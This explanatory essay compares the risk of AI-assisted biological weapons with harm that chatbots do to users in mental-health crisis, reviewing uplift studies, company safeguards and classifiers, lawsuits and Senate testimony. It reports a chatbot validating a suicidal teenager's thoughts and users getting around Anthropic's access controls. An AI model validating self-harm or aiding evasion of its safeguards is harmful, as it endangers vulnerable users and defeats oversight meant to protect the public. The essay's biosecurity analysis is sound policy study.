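# AI-Assisted Bioweapons and Everyday Chatbot Harms: How the Two Risks Are Judged and Handled

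## The two risks and how they came to be compared

People who study the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay a great deal of attention to biological weapons. They fear that a model could help someone cause an outbreak that they couldn't have caused alone, and AI companies rank this among the most serious misuses they can foresee. No such case is known. Most of the documented harm from chatbots has been to their users, for example when someone in a mental-health crisis gets worse, comes to depend on the chatbot, or finds it going along with a delusion. People disagree about whether companies, researchers and governments give each danger the effort it deserves. This is hard to judge because the dangers differ in almost every respect that matters for comparing them.

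### Two examples

Suppose someone with no training in biology wants to cause an outbreak and asks a chatbot for help. He already has search engines and textbooks, so the chatbot adds danger only to the extent that it helps him do more than he could with those. Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. A chatbot that repeats an alarming encyclopedia entry gives him no uplift, but one that supplies knowledge he could not have found himself might give him a lot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told US senators in his *Written Testimony* (2023) that certain steps toward a biological weapon take specialized knowledge that is not available through Google or in textbooks. The man would also need a laboratory and materials. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities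 in biology* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes physical access as a remaining barrier but not an absolute one.

His questions may look much like a vaccine researcher's. Biology is *dual-use*, meaning that knowledge and tools used in legitimate science can also cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences rather than text. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used them to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A company that blocked every question near the subject would also block such work.

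The other example is a real person, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate subcommittee in his *Written Testimony* (2025) that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework help and that over several months it became his closest companion. By his father's account, its replies encouraged Adam to withdraw from his family and validated his darkest thoughts, and the conversation continued even though hotline messages appeared from time to time. The family has sued OpenAI, so this is one side's account in a legal dispute. It also leaves open how much of what happened would have happened without the chatbot, a question much like the one about uplift.

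*Everyday harms* are injuries to people from ordinary chatbot use, especially to users' mental health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI sorts the harms it tracks into three groups: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Polls often use the phrase more broadly to include fraud and job loss. A poll in which most people say they worry more about everyday harms than about catastrophe may therefore be weak evidence of concern about users in crisis.

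### How the risks differ

The user in an AI-assisted biological attack would be the attacker, and most victims would be strangers who never used the chatbot, whereas in the Raine case the user was the one who died. A company can refuse a would-be attacker and close his account with little loss if it has judged him correctly, but a flat refusal may leave a suicidal user worse off. In the Harvard Gazette interview *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, Ryan McBain, a health economist at Harvard Medical School, made this point. He wants chatbots to give a sympathetic reply and a hotline number, and thinks they should not penalize people for sharing an emotional state. He also thinks a well-tested chatbot could do a lot of good for people who cannot get treatment.

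Intent doesn't cleanly separate the two cases. An attacker means to hurt people, while nobody at a chatbot company sets out to hurt a teenager. But a user in crisis may deliberately ask for dangerous information, and the Raines accuse OpenAI of caring more about speed and market share than about young people's safety, which is at least an accusation of negligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, sorts risks partly by intent. It places biological and chemical risks under malicious use and has a separate category for systemic risks, such as threats to human autonomy. Its table of contents has no heading for harm to users' mental health.

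The two risks differ greatly in frequency. Successful biological attacks of any sort are exceedingly rare, and none had involved AI as of February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, has started a weapons project on its own. Chatbots, by contrast, talk with users in distress all the time. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which the newsletter Platformer calculated to be some 1.2 million people. That figure counts people who showed signs of distress. It does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, and ChatGPT may have helped many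 of them.

A single biological attack could do far more harm than a single bad chatbot conversation. In a 2026 essay quoted by Transformer, Amodei fears that among the many people who might wish to kill millions, one will eventually do it if the means become easy enough. A chatbot conversation that goes wrong hurts one user and the people close to them, and the total harm grows with the number of users. The two risks therefore call for different standards of success. OpenAI reports that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies to users in distress that fell short of what the company wanted. Measuring a reduction is sensible when each bad reply does limited damage, but a large percentage reduction is much less reassuring in biology if a single failure could cause a pandemic. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance"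 would be enough for biology (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, Fortune).

Nobody has measured the probability of an AI-assisted bioweapon attack, and Transformer describes the warnings about one as resting on limited evidence. It is therefore too simple to call that risk rare and enormous, and everyday chatbot harms common and small.

### What a company can see

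Most people use chatbots that run on a company's own servers, so the company can monitor their conversations. A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help, from training to account bans. One common kind is a *classifier*, a separate model that checks conversations and flags or blocks some of them. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its biology safeguards included such monitors across its products, backed by human reviewers, and that it might report egregious cases to the police.

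People in crisis often say so outright, which helps companies detect everyday harms up to a point, whereas attackers have every reason to disguise what they are doing. But OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages, or buried in an otherwise ordinary chat. It added that methods it was developing for self-harm and violence might later prove useful in biology. Because dangerous conversations are rare, a detector sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag many harmless ones. Detection also doesn't help unless someone acts on it. Raine told the senators that OpenAI's systems internally flag messages from people like his son, and that the company calls neither parents nor the authorities. Companies also generally cannot see what happens after a user closes the chat.

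Detected attempts can mislead in the opposite direction. In September 2026, the technology commentator Mike Elgan (2026) wrote about a new Anthropic report on misuse and said that attempts to develop biological weapons with AI were already happening. His headline, *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, doesn't distinguish these attempts from actual weapons, though an attempt that a company notices is a long way from a weapon.

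All of this assumes that a company runs the model. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the model's parameters, run it on their own machines and alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the release of such a model as irreversible and its safeguards as relatively easy to remove. This matters most for deliberate misuse, since an attacker would make the effort to remove the safeguards. But a company can't see how either an attacker or a lonely user is using a downloaded model, and OpenAI's estimates of distress cover only ChatGPT.

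The biological worry is mainly about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, not by size or computing power, so a model can fall behind it without changing. Everyday harms are not tied to the frontier in this way. When Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, it ran on GPT-4o, which is no longer near the frontier. Much of what outsiders know about either risk comes from *system cards*, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, covers its safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model under stricter protections. In October 2025 OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) on users in mental and emotional distress, so system cards now cover both risks.

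### From 2023 to 2026

Warnings about biological weapons came first. In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The results alarmed the researchers, but the exercise could not measure how much chatbots add to a non-expert's ability to cause harm, because it included no laboratory work and no comparison group using the internet alone. That same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argued that chatbots might lower the barriers for non-experts, and that combining them with specialized biological design tools could also increase the harm an attacker could do.

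Officials soon took notice. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes into the White House complex to brief them on what he said a chatbot had helped him plan. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) opens with this episode. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that current models could fill in some of the harder steps toward a biological weapon "incompletely and unreliably", and that within two to three years they might fill in all of them unless developers took precautions. Senators of both parties were alarmed, as Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Amodei was forecasting what models would be able to do, so the absence of an attack since then doesn't settle whether he was right.

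In the same testimony, Amodei listed the short-term risks of AI as privacy, copyright, bias, factual accuracy and misinformation. He mentioned child safety elsewhere but did not list the risk to users in crisis, which suggests that people were not yet discussing it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the first safeguards of a stricter class that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to require them. It preferred to have them working before they were needed. It deliberately limited them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stated that they were not meant to address unrelated problems. A month later OpenAI said that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level for biology in its own policy, meaning that they could meaningfully help novices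 with basic relevant training to create known threats. OpenAI did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

By then bereaved parents had begun to sue AI companies. They included Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell died by suicide at 14, and Matthew Raine, whose teenage son Adam also died by suicide. Both testified in the Senate on September 16, 2025 (The Public's Radio, *Their teenage sons died by suicide*), at what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls the first major hearing by US lawmakers on chatbot safety. The parents testified to the subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, whereas the subcommittee on privacy and technology had heard the warnings about biological weapons in 2023. Raine recalled that on the day Adam died, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken publicly of releasing AI systems and gathering feedback while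 the stakes were relatively low. "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked. Six weeks later OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of distress. It also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

In 2026 the debate turned to which dangers deserve more effort. The economics blogger Noah Smith is fairly calm about most AI risks, but not about bioterrorism. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, he guesses off the top of his head that it has about a 10% chance of bringing down civilization. A technology founder argued nearly the opposite in a forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, urging safety advocates to lead with concrete harms close at hand because those move the public to act. Someone could accept this advice about persuasion and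 still think the catastrophic risks are larger. In September the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether talk of doom was accurate, hype before a stock-market listing, or a distraction from less popular subjects such as the concentration of wealth and power. She wrote in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that she did not know, and that the truth was probably somewhere in the middle.

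## Why researchers single out biological weapons

By July 2025, every safety framework that a frontier AI company had published mentioned biological risk, as Anthropic noted in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic admitted that singling out biology isn't an obvious choice, because chatbots have many uses and people can also misuse them for fraud, hacking and much else.

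Researchers who worry about biological weapons generally argue that a contagious agent can spread far beyond where it is released. Its materials are easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon, so the main obstacle for would-be attackers has been a lack of expertise. AI models now supply that expertise cheaply to anyone who can type a question, so in their view a few attackers could do great damage. People who study biological weapons dispute nearly every step of this argument. Even Anthropic calls the danger low-probability and high-impact, and says its own staff disagree about how large it is.

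### A chain of steps

To carry out an attack, someone has to want to do it, learn how, get the materials, produce the agent and release it. If he fails at any of these, there is no attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of such a chain, with N steps between the intention and the event. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances of completing each one:

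P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

The following example illustrates this with invented numbers for a hypothetical weapon. A man has already decided to attack, so his chance at the first step is 100%. AI raises his chance of getting the necessary knowledge from 10% to 80% and changes nothing else. The last two columns show the same case with production a hundred times harder.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Harder production, without AI | Harder production, with AI |
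|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knowledge | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Materials | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Production | 5% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Release | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

AI multiplies the man's chance of success by eight in both versions, so it adds risk even when production is the bottleneck. The bottleneck does keep his overall chance small. With the harder production step, even perfect knowledge would leave him with a chance of 1 in 20,000. The eightfold increase also depends on how little he could have learned without AI. If a library and a search engine already gave him an 80% chance of finding out what he needed, a perfect chatbot could only raise that to 100%, and his overall chance would go up by a quarter.

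The steps in a real attack are not independent. A chatbot that can explain why an experiment failed helps with production as well as knowledge, and the two gains multiply. An attack that looks easier may also tempt more people to try. Both effects would make the table's figures too low.

Sandberg and Nelson modeled who would probably be behind an attack. In their model, an actor's chance of success at each step rises with his "power" along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. They found that if an attack happened, a strong actor would probably be behind it, even though there are far fewer of them. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance at every step, while 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. Over five steps, the weak actors would carry out 0.1 successful attacks on average and the strong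 ones 5.9. With only three steps, however, the weak actors would carry out 10 and the strong ones 7.3.

The abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* describes the same reversal: as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the main source of danger. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step holds actors back the most. In a reply, Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson believe that the many weak actors make up most of the danger, but their abstract supports this only when there are few steps. Montague also notes their caveat that their conclusion about which actors matter most might no longer hold if one step were much harder than all the others.

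I think this explains a good deal of the disagreement about AI.

If a chatbot makes success at a step nearly certain for everyone, that step is effectively no longer an obstacle. Someone who expects AI to remove two or three steps should therefore worry about the many weak actors, while someone who expects it to remove at most one should still worry mainly about the strong ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also breaks an attack into steps, because governments can intervene at any of them. It adds that pathogens and toxins can already cause harm without AI.

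### Contagion and materials

Disease has killed on a scale that few weapons can match. Transformer cites an estimate that five to eight million Aztecs died of smallpox in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans brought it to the Americas. Those deaths were mostly incidental to the conquest, but in 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred died in Ohio Country that year, and it is unclear how many of those deaths his plan caused. There is therefore good historical evidence that a contagious disease can kill millions, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can cause deaths on that scale.

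Many biological weapons are not contagious. Toxins harm only the people exposed to them, and anthrax, which someone sent through the US mail in 2001, does not normally pass from person to person. An attack with such a weapon can be terrible, but it doesn't keep spreading from victim to victim. A toxin plot is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

Anthropic argues that the scarcity of materials used to be a "passive" defense and that this defense is weakening, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard kits and laboratory equipment are easy to buy. But Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, told the Guardian that any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb but would have nowhere to get the uranium, and that the same goes for biological weapons, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. These claims are compatible, since materials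 can be easier to get than they used to be and still hard to get, though the people best placed to say how hard have good reasons not to publish the answer.

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande took test tubes into the White House complex. RAND describes their contents as ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic "if properly assembled", and presents the episode as a sign that AI had collapsed the barriers to such weapons. Casagrande showed that someone like him, a scientist and former weapons inspector, could get instructions and ingredients. But his demonstration, too, leaves open whether a novice could assemble the ingredients, because it didn't test that.

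### Expertise and tacit knowledge

An attacker needs some *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions convey poorly. An experienced biologist may recognize from a slight change in appearance that a reaction is ready, without being able to explain how. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Working out why a delicate experiment failed is also a skill that people can't learn from a textbook alone.

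Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefense program at George Mason University, bases a similar argument on history. She told the Guardian that hands-on experience was essential to past state weapons programs. Eukaryote Writes Blog summarizes her book on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs and that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, all of which spent heavily and got little of military use. Secrecy was part of the reason, because managers had to take their subordinates' results on trust. The blogger finds her conclusions tempting but hasn't checked the facts behind them.

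These programs had poor military results, but according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Soviet scientists still developed agents that were more virulent, resistant to treatment or harder to diagnose. Those scientists had the backing of a large state, so their success is weak evidence of what an amateur could do. An AI model wouldn't stop an organization from hiding its failures from itself. It might let a small group work with fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who could reveal the secret, but this is a guess.

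Warnings that biology would soon become easy also predate chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, calls it a "myth" that amateur biology would put weapons within terrorists' reach. It quotes a 2003 article saying the home molecular laboratory was not far off, and a 2008 article that imagined "practically anybody with an average IQ" creating new organisms in a garage. Nobody is known to have made a biological weapon in a garage since. That is a reason to ask for evidence behind the warnings about chatbots, but it doesn't refute them, because chatbots, unlike laboratory kits, can answer questions when something goes wrong.

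Anthropic's reply to the tacit-knowledge objection draws on a pilot it ran in 2024, in which eight people tried basic laboratory tasks. Those with access to Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well, which made Anthropic suspect that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many believe. If novices can manage with the internet alone, the difficulty of laboratory work protects us less than the critics say, which strengthens the case for concern, but AI also has less to add, which weakens it. Anthropic acknowledges that eight people doing simple tasks can't establish either point. A much larger trial has since found that AI gave novices no significant benefit.

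### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

Anthropic argues that a chatbot could help an attacker in ways the internet can't, even though companies train chatbots largely on existing text. It says that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, told Transformer that typing one question and getting a synthesized answer is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

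Scientists who test chatbots for AI companies have had alarming conversations with them. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that a chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it" (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. This response is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument that an advanced model could provide otherwise inaccessible knowledge.

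Relman's account is better evidence about experts than about novices, because he knew enough to ask good questions and to tell which answers made sense. A novice might not notice when a chatbot is wrong. Joe Torres, who worked on the larger laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave plausible but false answers. According to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks models like Claude have a relatively limited net effect on today's biological risk. He warns that models built specifically for biological research could change that.

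AI agents might weaken the objection that a chatbot only gives advice. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a team at RAND has been exploring whether agents could lower the expertise needed to make a weapon. An agent that can plan work and run specialized software takes over some tasks that a novice would otherwise have to understand. The novice still has to do the physical work or get somebody else to do it.

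### Why there have been so few attacks

If biological weapons are as accessible as the argument suggests, we would expect to have seen more of them. When Swiss life scientists discussed the subject for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years, and that only one large-scale misuse connected with research had occurred, the anthrax letters of 2001.

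There are two main explanations for why biological attacks are so rare, and they have different implications for AI. One is that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism of any kind because most people don't want to do it. If so, better access to knowledge will turn few people into attackers.

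The other explanation, given in the forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, is that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The post concedes that past bioterrorism was "extremely rare and fortunately wimpy" but attributes this mostly to the limits of technology. Amodei's fear of the malicious but otherwise average person rests on the same belief about motive.

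Aum Shinrikyo fits the second explanation fairly well. The cult had the will to kill strangers, and it had money and members that a lone attacker lacks, but its biological program achieved little. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon. Experts who spoke to The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cite the cult as the kind of group that AI might help. Whether AI would have made the difference depends on whether the biological program failed because the cult lacked information or because it lacked practical skill and good organization. We also can't infer from one group how many others would try.

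### Novices, trained scientists and states

People who worry about novices do so mostly because there are so many of them. Each has a tiny chance of success, but they far outnumber trained virologists, and no government can watch them all. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security experts. In it, 70% said that AI was already adding meaningfully to the risk that someone would develop a bioweapon, or would be within two to three years. The experts saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The survey shows that the worry is widespread among security specialists, but not how large the risk is, since they were giving their judgment and had no attacks to count.

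Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, worries more about people who already have laboratories and training. In the Guardian article that Digi24 summarizes, she says that AI amplifies their expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. A skilled team could use AI to look for genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. According to Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek summary of the same article, she considers this the most serious concern at present. For everyone else, she lists obstacles that information doesn't remove: practical experience, materials, equipment, testing, large-scale production and dispersal.

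Pačesa agrees with Lentzos that materials and facilities are important but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He says that someone who already has them and wants to do harm won't gain much from AI. If he is right, AI gives neither novices nor experts enough help to matter, because novices lack a laboratory and experts who have one can already do most of the work without AI. Lentzos's view is more plausible for new or modified agents, where even a good team has a lot to find out, while Pačesa's is more plausible for known agents, which a good team could already handle.

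Because the forum post focuses on the threat from weaker actors, it recommends that society concentrate on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on better safeguards in AI models. These measures would do less to stop a state that has its own scientists and can make its own materials. States have other reasons to hold back, such as the risk of retaliation and the danger to their own people, but those reasons have not always been enough. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War.

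### The five cases that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before. The scientists were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and they or their suppliers had got around its controls. Anthropic banned the accounts and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

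Three cases involved viruses. In one, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed changes to a mosquito-borne virus that would affect how it spreads and evades immunity. A military research institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and shut down its accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

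Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plans were at an early stage, and the researcher used some of Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. In the remaining virus case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The application concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, and the classifier did not block it.

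The last two cases involved toxins and had largely medical goals, such as new painkillers. Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it let most of this work through, as intended. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the toxin descriptions vague in progress reports to a national research program.

Nobody has shown that any of this was weapons work. Anthropic says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and it doesn't present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the scientists are unnamed partly because Anthropic was unsure what they were trying to do. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology.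 Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* explains that researchers often study how naturally occurring mutations affect a virus, which can help them understand and treat disease.

Anthropic's suspicion rests largely on the setting: the military institute, the concealment and the efforts to evade its controls. The concealment could be innocent, since a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide his location to use Claude for any purpose. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain innocently, though scientists also keep unpublished work from rivals. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of people who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, believed their research was basic or defensive. So a scientist's good faith doesn't prove that his program is harmless. But a reader who takes this reasoning too far could accept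 nothing as evidence of innocence.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases are the ones it found most notable, so they can't be treated as typical. They involve trained scientists with institutions behind them, which makes them more relevant to Lentzos's worry than to the fear of novices. The cases show that Claude saved these scientists time, but they don't show that it gave anyone a weapon.

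### An alleged plot in India and a warning from MI5

The clearest allegation of an attempt to do harm comes from India, where police in 2025 investigated a doctor and several others over a suspected plot involving ricin, a deadly toxin. According to Digi24's summary of the Guardian article, the suspects allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look up how to produce it. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Ricin isn't contagious, and a doctor has more training than the complete novices many warnings describe. If the allegations are true, the case still shows that people who want to use a biological toxin may turn to a chatbot, much as they would once have turned to a search engine.

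Terrorists already use AI for purposes other than biological weapons. University of Cambridge research, reported by the Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. This supports Anthropic's expectation that terrorists will take up AI as they took up social media and encrypted messaging. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, where the practical obstacles are greater.

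On October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of the British security service MI5, said that bioweapons were the misuse of AI to which he would "attach greatest weight", though this danger was "not yet realised". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that, when he took questions afterwards, he said AI might give relatively unsophisticated attackers abilities they now lack and might also generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. He also said that many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had not found them easy to get, which supports the view that lack of ability has held them back more than lack of desire.

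McCallum said he was "not easy to alarm" after 30 years of assessing threats, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). He also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre to separate real dangers from bluster. His judgment deserves some weight because MI5 sees intelligence that outside researchers don't, which also means they can't check it. He said his teams had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he made no such claim about biological weapons.

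## What studies of AI help in biology have found

Researchers can't directly test how much AI helps a would-be attacker, because that would mean asking people to make a weapon. Instead, they use knowledge tests, in which participants answer hard biology questions; planning exercises, in which experts grade participants' plans; and wet-lab studies, in which participants do the physical work with harmless materials. To measure how much AI adds (its "uplift"), a study also needs a comparison group that has only the internet, and some well-known studies have lacked one.

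The closer a test comes to real laboratory work, the less AI seems to help. Novices using mid-2025 models answered questions far better than novices without them. But in the one large laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without it. Both results come from the same generation of models, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

### Knowledge questions

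The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions directly, without human participants. Models began outscoring experts on such tests some time ago. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, while virologists answering within their own specialties got 22.1%. Open-weight models have also outscored experts. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 that the company tested scored between 48% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, where a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

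These scores measure how well a model does when an expert has written the question, chosen the right terms and included the details that matter. Novices have to do this themselves, so their results with the same model could be much worse.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how 57 novices performed with AI models and with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Most of them did one long coding task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants in the AI condition could use several leading models at once and check them against each other. The longest tasks allowed up to 13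 hours.

Novices with models answered just over 17% of questions correctly, about three and a half times the rate of those without, who got about 5% right. Their odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 4.16 times as high, a measure that exaggerates the difference in accuracy a little. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. This is a large effect, though the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

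Experts working without AI had scores on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The experts scored higher on general molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. They had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

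On one long virology task, the models made no clear difference, and novices without them scored slightly higher (58.2% to 53.4%). The researchers had given every participant the key published paper for that task, and they suspect a model would have helped most with finding it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right source quickly, which is useful to an attacker but falls well short of teaching him biology. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

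The study also has weaknesses. Ten people produced most of the written answers, and some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack. All participants knew which condition they were in. But the effect is so large, and appears on so many of the tests, that these flaws probably don't account for it.

Two of the study's less prominent findings matter for laboratory work. The models often scored higher by themselves than the novices did with their help, so the novices were ignoring or spoiling good answers. The novices were also badly overconfident. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that loses one point on a test can waste a week of laboratory work.

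### Planning exercises

Planning exercises test whether people can produce a coherent plan, not only whether they can find correct answers. RAND published an early one in 2024. It divided participants into 15 teams, gave some of them a language model as well as the internet, and asked experts to judge their plans for a biological attack. The models made no statistically significant difference, with a P value of 0.64, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. This P value means that if the models had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and their safeguards hindered the participants.

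OpenAI ran a bigger exercise the same year with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students, and gave the AI groups a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they show that plans did not suddenly improve when people first got chatbots.

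Anthropic's more recent trials with experts had different results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that PhD-level biologists did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In the trial reported in the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The ratio in this second trial was about 1.7, lower than for Opus 4.5, but that doesn't show that the newer model helps less. The trials had different participants, and a control group that already scores 0.37 leaves less room for a large multiple.

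Anthropic's results are the best evidence that AI now helps trained biologists plan dangerous work. But Anthropic was testing its own products, and outsiders can't examine the plans, for good reason.

Novices in Anthropic's earlier planning trials also did notably better with Claude. Zhang and colleagues say this was one factor in the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They note that such uplift studies have often had only eight to ten participants.

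Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues carried out with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, is far larger. Its 527 participants wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and about 140 of them worked on biology. Those 140 had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They read a profile of a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and planned as if they were him. Some used a pre-release model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

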